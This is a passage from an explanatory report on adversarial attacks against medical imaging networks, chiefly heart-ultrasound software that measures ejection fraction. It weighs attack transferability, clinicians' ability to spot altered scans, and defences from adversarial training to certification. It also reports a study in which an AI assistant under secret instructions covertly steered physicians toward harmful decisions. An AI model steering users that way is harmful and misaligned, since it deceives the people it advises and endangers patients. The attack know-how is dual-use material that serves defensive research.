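| Same design, other half of the data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other half of the data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as much of the other data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

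The attack was weaker on all three kinds of image when the attacker's data or network design differed from the target's. On retinal photographs, an attacker with a different design and a smaller set of other patients' images lowered the network's score only from 0.86 to 0.80. Real attackers might do even less damage, because their images might come from another hospital with different machines, whereas the attacker's and target's images in this test came from the same collection.

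The remaining damage came from the adversarial design of the changes. When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the same changes among the pixels at random, the scores fell by no more than 0.01. Malik and colleagues' frequency attack on heart MRI lacked this kind of control.

Pretraining could undo much of the protection. When both retinal networks were pretrained on ImageNet and shared a design and training data, the attack cut the score from 0.94 to 0.00. Even with different designs, the score fell to 0.24, compared with 0.55 for networks trained from scratch. But the attacker has to use the same pretraining. If only the real network was pretrained, its score fell no further than 0.80, even when the designs were the same.

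The effect was smaller on chest X-rays, where pretraining both networks lowered the score under attack from 0.48 to 0.31 when they shared a design and from 0.64 to 0.50 when they didn't. On lymph node tissue, pretrained networks were more resistant to attack. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was larger where pretraining helped more on unaltered images, with gains of 0.08 on the retina, 0.03 on X-rays and none on tissue. They suggest that networks which benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from it, and so resemble one another more. That is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

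They also simulated a hospital with a small private collection by training networks on a tenth as many images. The pretrained retinal network was still vulnerable. Its score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute network had the same design but was trained on other patients. The score of the version trained from scratch only fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but this is weak evidence of resistance to attack because its score on unaltered images was already low.

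Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical networks may not be very easy to attack without their weights. On chest X-rays, the researchers judged even the 1% change faintly visible, though they did not ask radiologists. This is a useful correction to Ma and colleagues' finding that far smaller changes suffice, which came from attacks that used the weights.

Heart software could lose some of this protection as developers build on public models trained on large video collections. If a product and an attacker's substitute both started from the same public model, attacks would probably transfer better, although nobody seems to have tested this on heart scans. Even then, raising an EF from 30% to 40% is much harder than causing some error, because the software has to draw a particular outline in particular frames. In the heart-symbol study, redrawing the outline failed when the attacker had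 to use a substitute model.

Someone who can run the software repeatedly has an advantage over the attacker in these experiments. They may not need the model's weights or a substitute model, as in Byra and colleagues' attack on liver scans.

For systems whose users have a reason to cheat and could do so unnoticed, Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep the network's design and details of its training data private, while still publishing how they tested it. They also suggest using custom designs and avoiding pretraining, if this doesn't reduce accuracy much. On the small retinal dataset, training from scratch lowered AUC by 0.27, a large drop that would affect every patient even if no one ever attacked the system.

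### Why not just swap the scan or edit the report?

Someone who can edit a scan could usually replace it with another patient's, fabricate one, or change the number in the report. Finlayson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect dishonest dermatologists to first submit photographs of other patients' moles, and to try adversarial changes only after insurers start checking that the photographs show the right patient.

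Heart ultrasound allows even simpler methods. A sonographer can hold the probe in a bad position, which was enough to mislead the model in Duffy and colleagues' simulations. Where staff trace the ventricle by hand, the sonographer can instead trace it wrongly.

The main argument for altering a scan rather than swapping it is that swapped scans are easier to catch, because software can compare them with the patient's earlier images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* adds that software could also search earlier submissions for the same anatomy under another name. An adversarial change would pass both checks. But this advantage matters only where somebody runs the checks, and they may work less well on heart ultrasound, where the same heart looks different from each angle.

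Bortsova and colleagues argued that fabricated scans were hard to control and make realistic, whereas a small adversarial change leaves a real scan looking real. Image generators have improved since then, so this argument is probably weaker now.

An edited report has a different weakness, because the original scan remains in the archive and anyone who runs the software on it again will get the true number. If the scan itself is altered, the same software will keep giving the same wrong answer, which helps the attacker because it looks like confirmation. But a different program may not make the same error, since many attacks transfer poorly, and a careful measurement by hand will expose it.

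A doctor reviewing an altered scan may not notice the attack, because the image still shows the patient's own heart and need not look suspicious. But the doctor can check the outline against the heart it is drawn on. An attacker who wants a false disease label can choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway. A false outline has to stay within a millimetre or two of the real border to be equally plausible.

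Adversarial noise gives an attacker only limited deniability. The wrong ejection fraction (EF) it produces looks like an ordinary software error, whereas an edited report may leave a record of who edited it. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that such noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, so if investigators had the original file to compare, the pattern would be strong evidence of intent. An attacker could much more easily explain away an awkward probe angle or odd scanner settings, which also require no expertise in neural networks.

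Scale does not clearly favour adversarial scans either. A program could alter thousands of scans without needing suitable replacements, but a program could also change thousands of numbers in reports with far less computing. A single pattern that worked on every scan would help the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* describes patches that cut accuracy to below 10% on all three image types it tested, even when they were made without the real network's weights. Those patches were large and visible, however, and Budathoki and Dhakal's search for a subtle pattern on heart ultrasound failed.

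The objection seems right for a doctor or technologist who can influence the final number directly. It is weaker for a trial sponsor or clinic that has to submit images to someone else's software, particularly if that person checks for swapped scans.

### Has anyone done it?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". That evidence is old, but later warnings also rely on demonstrations and hypothetical cases. In 2022, Levy and colleagues were still urging hospitals to prepare before the attacks became more mainstream, and ENISA's 2023 osteoporosis case is hypothetical.

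The confirmed security failures show that people can reach medical data without permission, but they are not evidence that anyone has altered a scan to fool a network. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could open them without hacking tools. Levy and colleagues report that over 500 healthcare organisations disclosed breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, and that researchers have shown how outsiders could get into image archives.

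A lack of confirmed cases is also less reassuring here than it would be for ransomware, which is obvious to its victims. According to the trade publication Professional Security, ENISA relied on publicly disclosed incidents for its first threat report on the health sector and acknowledged that healthcare organisations under-report them. Hospitals may also be reluctant to admit that a cyberattack put patients at risk, because they could face liability. They might never recognise a successful attack on a heart label, because staff who found a wrong EF would probably just measure it again and correct the record.

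## Would a clinician notice?

A clinician would probably not notice that someone had altered a scan, and would notice a wrong outline only some of the time. Nobody seems to have shown cardiologists a deliberately altered heart scan, so the evidence comes from ECGs, mammograms, X-rays and a trial of heart software on ordinary scans. Most of these studies test whether doctors can tell that an image is fake. For heart labels, it matters more whether they can tell that the software's outline or number is wrong, which they could do without suspecting an attack.

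### Spotting an altered image

The closest test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical signal. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, altered ECGs so that a network misread the heart's rhythm. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) left small square steps that no heart produces, so they also developed an attack that smooths the changes by averaging each one with its neighbours. Two specialists then looked at pairs of traces and tried to tell the altered one from the original. According to the 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, the specialists were right for 95% of the PGD traces but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%.

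Even 62% probably overstates how well a doctor in a clinic would do, because the doctor has no original to compare. Changes to a scan may also be harder to see than changes to an ECG. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) plotted the same altered numbers as a curve and as shades of grey, and the changes stood out more in the curve. This was one illustration, not a test of readers, but it suggests that an altered ultrasound image is at least as hard to spot as an altered ECG.

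Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) at the University of Pittsburgh tested a more visible kind of alteration in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained image generators to add cancerous-looking tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images fooled a cancer classifier in 251 (69%) of the 363 cases where it had read the original correctly. Removing a cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding one worked on 209 of 319.

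Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new images. The table gives the percentages they got right before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
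|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 → 30 | 94 → 85 |
| 13 years | 51 → 65 | 65 → 49 |
| 12 years | 35 → 51 | 100 → 97 |
| 7 years | 71 → 70 | 94 → 95 |
| Under 1 year | 44 → 27 | 61 → 65 |

Radiologists recognised 29% to 71% of the altered images, but this commonly quoted range leaves out false alarms. The least experienced reader judged 44% of the altered images and 39% of the real ones to be altered, which is not much better than guessing. Only the reader with seven years' experience did well on both altered and real images.

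The results reported by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues give little support to their view that training shows promise. The five readers' overall accuracy averaged 64% both before and after the training session. The reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved, but the one with 13 years' experience caught more altered images mainly by judging more images to be altered, whether or not they were.

Unlike adversarial noise, these alterations changed the anatomy shown in the mammogram. The Pittsburgh researchers argue that experts may catch the noise more easily, because the software's answer no longer matches the picture. They didn't ask their readers for a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't test this. The argument is convincing when the software misses a tumour, but much less so when it misplaces a ventricle's border by a millimetre.

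RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, that went further and used wholly fabricated X-rays. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 images, half of them fake. In the first phase, they assessed the quality of 154 X-rays, 77 of them generated by GPT-4o, and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed unusual, only seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

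That 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were any fakes, not the share of fakes they spotted. The other ten didn't mention any, even though half the X-rays they read were artificial. JUCM reports that diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both the real and the fake images, so the radiologists read the fakes carefully and competently, as if they showed real patients.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% (range 58% to 92%). The abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* gives 70% for another 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, a specialised generator. Years of experience made no difference. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a similar result in another study of synthetic radiological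 images.

The telltale signs in the AI-generated radiographs included overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. An adversarially altered scan wouldn't have them, because it starts from a real scan. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) also acknowledges that future updates to the generator may remove some of these flaws.

Readers did better when they knew to look for fakes, and that finding does apply to heart scans, but a hospital can't keep its doctors that suspicious all day. If someone altered one scan in every 10,000, the best Pittsburgh reader would have about a 70% chance of catching it but would also reject about 600 genuine scans. With that many false alarms, people would soon stop acting on the warnings.

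### Trusting a wrong result

Doctors do much better when they ignore the software and read the traces themselves. Han and colleagues also asked their two specialists whether the original and altered traces showed the same class of rhythm, and on average they said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs. A cardiologist reading the altered trace alone would therefore nearly always give the same diagnosis as before the attack, even when the network's output had changed.

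But doctors usually see the software's answer while they are forming their own, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. They caught the error in the other three quarters, one of the more encouraging results for human review.

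Mammogram readers did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
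|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) reports that readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion that made a lesion look benign than one that made it look worse. If cardiologists share this tendency, it would add to the danger of a falsely high EF, which makes the heart look healthier than it is.

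A BI-RADS category is a judgement, though, whereas a cardiologist can check an EF by tracing the ventricle again. Elnaeem points out that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan. Sonographers can take another clip if something looks odd, which should help, but they also work under time pressure.

The most striking result about bad advice comes from a study that didn't involve images. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted on 7 October and not yet peer reviewed, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for a series of decisions about patients in neurological intensive care. Every physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

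The physicians made harmful choices in 49% of the targeted decisions with the hostile assistant, compared with 2% with the helpful one. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected it was systematically steering them. Clinical experience did not clearly protect them.

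The 49% figure can't be applied to heart scans, because a chatbot can argue for its answer and respond to doubts, whereas measurement software only gives a number. The experiment still undercuts the idea that a doctor's power to make the final decision is itself a safeguard. It also raises the possibility that an honest assistant given a false EF by another program could offer the doctor good reasons for the wrong treatment, which nobody seems to have tested.

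General AI training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. Those whose chatbot suggestions contained planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

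### How cardiologists review an ejection fraction

The best evidence on heart measurements comes from a trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,495 echocardiograms to have the first outline of the left ventricle drawn by either software or a sonographer. A cardiologist then saw the full examination with that outline and could move the border, which changed the ejection fraction (EF). The cardiologists didn't know who had drawn the outline and mostly couldn't tell. They guessed correctly for 32% of the studies, wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

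The trial shows how far cardiologists move from the initial EF they are given, although it contained no altered scans or planted errors. Their final EF differed on average by 2.8 points from the software's initial value and by 6.3 points from the EF that a cardiologist had independently reported for the same scan in the past. When a sonographer had drawn the first outline, the final EF differed by 3.8 points from the sonographer's value and by 7.2 points from the past report.

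He and colleagues attribute the pattern to an "anchoring effect", in which the first value pulls the final one towards it. Some of the gap could have other causes, since the earlier cardiologist may have measured a different heartbeat and good software leaves less to correct. But anchoring is a natural explanation for much of it, and the sonographers' results suggest that it also happens when the first value comes from a person.

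In the earlier example, the software reports a patient's true EF of 30% as 40%. If the cardiologist lowers that value by the average 2.8 points, it stays above the 35% limit for a defibrillator. In the trial, the cardiologist's review moved only 22 of 1,740 software readings (1.3%) across that limit.

Cardiologists evidently do overrule the software when they see something wrong. In the trial, they changed 63% of its readings, and changed 17% by more than five points. The changes had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about twice their average size, so most must have been small and a few very large. We can't tell from the trial whether cardiologists would notice this error, but their reviews were brief, with a median of 54 seconds for examinations that mostly contained between 60 and 120 videos.

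The EF itself would not raise suspicion either. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a system tested on more than 14,000 examinations. Its EFs were close to the manual ones on average, but the limits of agreement were about 15 points either way, so a false rise of ten points fits inside that range. Ordinary software errors can also make an EF look falsely normal. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* found that two models tended to give EFs of 50% to 70%, which look normal, on noisy or unusual images, whatever the patient's true EF.

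### When does an outline on the screen help?

An outline lets the doctor compare the label with the image, so it helps most with obvious errors, such as a label that spills into the atrium. Subtle errors are harder to see. The error in the example, a millimetre or so, is about six pixels wide on a display that shows 16 cm of the chest in 800 pixels. A careful reader could see a gap that wide against a sharp edge, but the edge of a ventricle on ultrasound is often blurred.

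The doctor also needs to see the outlines on both frames, the full ventricle and the contracted one. Each outline may look acceptable alone, but a doctor who sees them side by side is more likely to notice that one follows the inner edge of the muscle and the other runs just inside that edge. The doctor can't make this comparison if the program displays only one frame or only the final percentage.

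The outline can fit perfectly even when the view label is wrong, so the doctor has to notice that the clip labelled "two-chamber" shows four chambers. A cardiologist who opens the clip should notice this easily, but one who reads only the report cannot.

An outline can even do harm if the software doesn't use it to calculate the EF, as in EchoNet-Dynamic. An attack on the network that estimates EF might leave the outline correct, and a doctor who checked it would then trust the false EF. The editable outline in the Cedars-Sinai trial was safer in this respect, because moving the border changed the EF.

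Elnaeem advises sonographers to check that every automated outline follows the right structure at the right moment in the heartbeat, and that the value is plausible compared with earlier scans. Elnaeem also advises measuring again by hand if the outline looks doubtful or if the two values differ by more than a locally agreed amount. The advice is sensible, but Elnaeem notes that nobody has tested the overall framework in practice. The plausibility check would probably miss a subtle error that a manual measurement would probably catch, but under these rules sonographers would often measure by hand because the outline looked doubtful.

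*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, which discusses how clinicians review machine-drawn outlines before cancer treatment, suggests showing them how uncertain the software is. That could help with ordinary mistakes but would be less reliable against an attacker, since in the examples Han and colleagues illustrate, the network gave the wrong heart rhythm with 100% confidence.

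Tracing the ventricle before seeing the software's outline would keep a cardiologist or sonographer from anchoring on it, but would also use up much of the time the software is meant to save. In the Cedars-Sinai trial, sonographers took a median of two minutes to trace each patient's ventricle by hand.

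## Which technical defences work, and how well?

Adversarial training, which means training a network on altered images with their correct labels, has the best results so far. It doesn't fully restore a network's accuracy, and it works best against changes like those used in training. Denoising a scan before labelling it helps a little. A digital signature would expose any change made to a file after signing, but hospitals appear to use them rarely. The few tests that included the heart seem to have used MRI or chest X-rays, so nobody knows how well these defences would protect software that reads echocardiograms.

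### Training on altered images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low loss after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the training images x and their correct labels y. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Developers can't find the most damaging change exactly, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD. They then update the weights once and compute new attacks on the updated network. A ten-step attack adds ten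 passes through the network to every update, so training takes about 11 times as long.

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to distinguish cancer from other findings, using half normal and half altered images in each batch. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.002, which is about half a grey level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

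| Scan | No attack, ordinary training | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| Mammogram | 76.4% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to a very small change, but it helped less as the attack's budget (the size of change allowed) grew. The scores may also be slightly too high. With a budget of 0.006, the ordinary networks scored 23.57% on mammograms and 6.36% on MRI, exactly 100% minus their scores without an attack. The attack had almost certainly reversed every answer, so answers that were originally wrong counted as correct. The same reversal could explain some of the correct answers after adversarial training.

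Joel and colleagues call their results "far from satisfactory" and cite an earlier study in which adversarial training generally didn't help on skin images, retinal scans or chest X-rays. They suggest that the two studies' results differ because of different training methods. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a network's original performance and often reduces accuracy somewhat.

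In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) presented ROG, a network that outlines organs and tumours on CT and MRI. One of its ten tasks is to outline the heart's left atrium. They reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using the "free" method, which uses each backward pass twice, once to adjust the altered scan and once to adjust the network's weights. The budget for altering the scan was 8/255.

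The training made ROG more robust on most tasks, usually without a large loss of accuracy on unaltered scans. It helped most with large organs, such as the liver, and clearly defined structures, such as the left atrium. This is encouraging for the heart's chambers, but the edge of the left ventricle on ultrasound is often much less clear than that of the left atrium on MRI.

Daza and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the attack. They adapted AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers use to test defences. Without adversarial training, ROG's average Dice score was 0.74. The strongest attack, an improved version of PGD, lowered it to 0.12, and the only one that doesn't use the network's weights lowered it to 0.58. Another had no effect, so a developer who used only that one would have concluded that an unprotected network was robust. The improved PGD did far more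 damage than ordinary PGD, so a defence tested only against ordinary PGD and similar or simpler attacks, like the one in Joel and colleagues' study, may be weaker than it looks.

The most favourable result comes from *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026). The paper studies a network that assesses CT image quality so that hospitals can choose the lowest adequate radiation dose. The network searches scans of a plastic block for small, faint discs, rates how visible each disc is, and marks its position.

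Balli and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It changed the visibility rating in 52% of cases before adversarial training and 7% afterwards, and the network found the discs about as well as before. But a one-step attack with a budget of around 0.1 still succeeded about 60% of the time. Retraining the network on altered images made in advance gave no improvement, because the attacks have to be updated as the network changes.

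Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on unaltered images, as it did in Mouton and colleagues' tests on images from patients. A network may avoid this loss when finding a disc on a nearly uniform background, because that task is simple and may not require the fragile patterns that help with real anatomy.

Some researchers combine adversarial training with filtering inside the network. In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) split images into coarse and fine detail and keep only some of that detail. On CT and ultrasound, they report better outlines with and without an attack, and a further gain from adding adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues used a similar idea in their more robust network for heart MRI.

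Dice is a poor measure of whether these defences would protect a patient's EF measurement. In the earlier example, an outline 5% too small in every dimension raised the measured EF from 30% to 40%. In a flat image, that outline still has a Dice score of 0.95, higher than EchoNet-Dynamic's score without an attack. A defence could therefore restore a network's usual Dice score and still leave the patient's measured EF on the wrong side of the cut-off for a defibrillator.

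### Cleaning the scan before labelling it

Other defences process each scan as it arrives, without changing the network. They are cheap, and a hospital or manufacturer could add one to software already in use. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested three of them on a U-Net that outlines thyroid lumps. Thyroid ultrasound images have the same grainy speckle as echocardiograms, although they don't show a beating organ.

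The attacks submitted up to 500 versions of an image to the network, checked the outline returned for each, and kept the version that did the most damage. They didn't use the network's weights. One attack strengthened the speckle near the border of the lump. The other, a phase attack, shifted the mid-sized waves that carry much of the tissue's texture. Both measured the damage against a radiologist's tracing, which a real attacker might not have, so Dietrich and McShannon describe the experiment as a stress test.

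The first defence labels five copies of the image, each randomly rescaled and blurred, and averages the results. The second blurs the image once and then replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The third, an ensemble, applies random shifts, noise and brightness changes to five copies, labels them, and gives more weight to labels that match across copies. The table gives average Dice scores for 31 lumps.

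| | No defence | Random rescaling and blurring | Denoising | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Phase attack | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Denoising worked best against the speckle attack, recovering about 36% of the lost score on average, while the other two defences recovered 28% to 29%. None of the three produced a statistically significant improvement against the phase attack.

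Dietrich and McShannon reasonably call the phase result inconclusive, because with 31 images the test had less than a 5% chance of confirming effects as small as the ones they saw. But the data do rule out a full recovery. The phase attack caused a loss of 0.11, and the highest recovery within the confidence intervals is only 0.07.

Denoising also made outlines about 14% larger on scans that nobody had altered, although the Dice score barely changed. In the "no attack" row, the average outline without a defence covered 76% of the real lump, and 81% of the outline was lump. With denoising, those figures were 81% and 76%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of the outline's size relative to the lump, which rose from 0.94 to 1.07.

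A blur that shifts the heart's borders would make volumes and wall thicknesses less reliable than the EF. If it moved the border of the ventricle outwards by 1 mm on every side in the patient with volumes of 150 mL and 105 mL, both volumes would rise by about 10%, but the EF would only fall from 30% to 29%. A manufacturer would have to correct for the shift.

Dietrich and McShannon aimed the attacks at the undefended network, then tested the same altered images with each defence. They say this reflects an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. But an attacker who submits images to working software sees the output with the defence in place, and so would be searching for changes that survive it, even without knowing it exists. The defences would probably recover less then.

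It's also doubtful that the altered images would pass unnoticed. The speckle attack changed at least one pixel by an average of 0.27, or about 69 of 255 grey levels, and no sonographer or radiologist judged the images.

A third, generic attack that changed one pixel at a time lowered the Dice score by only 0.01 with the same 500 tries. An attacker limited to that many tries therefore needs a method suited to ultrasound. Limiting how many images a user can submit is a sensible precaution.

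### Detecting an altered scan

A detector is designed to recognise an altered scan and reject it. *Safeguarding AI medical imaging* (2023), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a detector built on a transformer. Adversarial changes have relatively little effect on the early layers of such a network, so the researchers trained extra classifiers on the output of those layers. If these classifiers disagree with the network's final answer, someone may have altered the scan. The researchers also combined the answers to make the label itself more robust.

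They tested the method on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, against attackers who knew everything about the network but nothing about the defence. Detectors have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past the defence, as Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) report in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. A test without such attacks shows only that the detector catches people who aren't trying to evade it. This has some value because some attackers are careless, but it provides little evidence that the detector would stop someone who has studied the product.

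Joel and colleagues found a more modest use for the same kind of measurement. They measured the smallest change that would alter the network's answer on each unaltered scan, then removed the 20% of scans that were easiest to attack. Accuracy on the rest rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammograms and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. By those figures, the removed scans contained about 85% of the network's mistakes on MRI, but only 39% on CT and 33% on mammograms.

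A hospital could send such scans to a doctor instead of relying on the software. This would catch some ordinary errors, which are more common than attacks, but it wouldn't identify an altered scan.

### What a guarantee covers

All the defences described so far have been tested only by experiment, so a stronger attack could always defeat them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the label.

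The usual method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, labels them all, and takes the most common label for each pixel. A small change to the scan can only shift the vote a little, so a label with a large majority can't lose. The guarantee covers any change with a total size of up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of the vote for the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If p is 75%, R is 0.67σ. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The software can't try every possible noise pattern, so it estimates p from a sample and gives the guarantee with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

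Laousy and colleagues applied this to medical segmentation in 2023, which they describe as a first. Their data included the Japanese chest X-rays that Bortsova and colleagues used for the heart symbol. Noise strong enough to give a useful guarantee normally ruins the outlines, so they first removed noise from each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The table gives the certified Dice scores for the best of their three networks. The first row shows the same network without noise or a guarantee.

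| Guaranteed radius R | Heart | Lungs | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

A guarantee exists for the outline of the heart's shadow on a chest X-ray, but it covers only very small changes. The largest guaranteed radius is a total change of 0.67. Spread evenly over a 512 × 512 pixel X-ray, that is 0.0013 per pixel, or a third of a grey level. Bortsova and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 2%, which could add up to about 10 over the whole image, or 15 times the largest guaranteed radius.

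The guarantee also doesn't mean the label is right. If the network labels part of the atrium as ventricle on the original scan, the software can certify that error. Results are poor for thin structures such as the collarbones, and would probably be worse for valve leaflets.

Where no label has a large enough majority, the software leaves the pixel blank, and the certified scores ignore those pixels. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes using a broader label in such cases. On a heart scan, a pixel that could be either ventricle or atrium might still get a guaranteed label of "heart". That label would not help measure EF, which depends on the border between the ventricle and the atrium.

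Even a few blank pixels could make a guarantee useless for treatment decisions. Suppose the certified part of the ventricle gives volumes of 150 mL and 105 mL, and the blank pixels around it could increase its area by up to 8% in each frame, making each volume up to about 12% larger. Depending on which frame the extra pixels belong to, the EF could be anywhere from 21% to 38%, a range that includes values on both sides of the 35% cut-off.

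Certification also takes a lot of computation. Laousy and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image. At that rate, a 32-frame ultrasound clip would need 3,200 passes through the denoiser and the network. Research on certification in medical imaging is still at an early stage. *CalCErt* (October 2026) extends certification from a network's labels to its confidence scores and cites only a few earlier medical studies. Nobody seems to have certified software that labels the heart's chambers.

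### Checking the outline and the number

Software can also check the result instead of the scan. The simplest checks use anatomy. The left ventricle should be a single region, lie inside its own muscle, and be smaller after contraction than before. Rules like these take almost no computation and would catch a ventricle that holds a litre of blood or has a negative EF, but they would miss the outline that is 5% too small.

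The quality checkers that Zhou and colleagues attacked are also limited by their training data. A checker has to learn from bad outlines, and Zhou and colleagues made theirs with U-Nets of different sizes and training lengths. A checker trained this way learns to recognise ordinary failures, but its training data include no outlines designed to look right, such as a smooth ventricle drawn slightly too small.

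A better check might use the heart muscle, whose volume barely changes during a beat. If the false outline reduces the measured volume of the contracted ventricle from 105 mL to 90 mL and the muscle's outer border does not move, the missing 15 mL of blood is counted as muscle. A muscle of 150 mL would then seem to grow by 10% when the heart contracts. Software could flag this if the ordinary error in the muscle outlines is clearly smaller than 10%. That error may be too large on ultrasound, where the outer border is often hard to see.

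Comparing neighbouring frames would expose an attack on a single frame, but not an error that builds gradually over the beat, since the real ventricle changes gradually too. Comparing the two apical views would help if the attacker altered only one of them, but a heart attack can also make the views disagree. Comparing the scan with an earlier one is useful until the patient starts treatment, because doctors then expect the EF to rise.

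Every check on a measurement needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and that threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. The check can therefore catch errors that fall far outside that variation, but it misses errors within it.

One defence is to run a second network on the same scan and compare the two ejection fraction (EF) readings. Many attacks transfer poorly, so a second network with a different design and training data would often give the correct EF. Dietrich and McShannon suggest combining different designs for this reason. But two of the leading models for reading EF from video each have a typical error of about 6.5 points. If those errors were unrelated, the two models would differ by more than 10 points on about 28% of ordinary scans. The true figure is probably lower, because both models will struggle with the same poor images. An alarm set at a 10-point difference would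 still give frequent false alarms, and it would catch an attack that added 10 points only about half the time.

A wrong view label should be easier to catch, because it is a category that can contradict other evidence. If the software labels a clip "two-chamber" and finds a right ventricle in it, one label must be wrong. It could also flag a supposed two-chamber clip that looks almost identical to the four-chamber one. An attacker would then have to get past several checks with the same altered clip. Nobody seems to have tested these checks, but they would need little new software.

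### Signing the file

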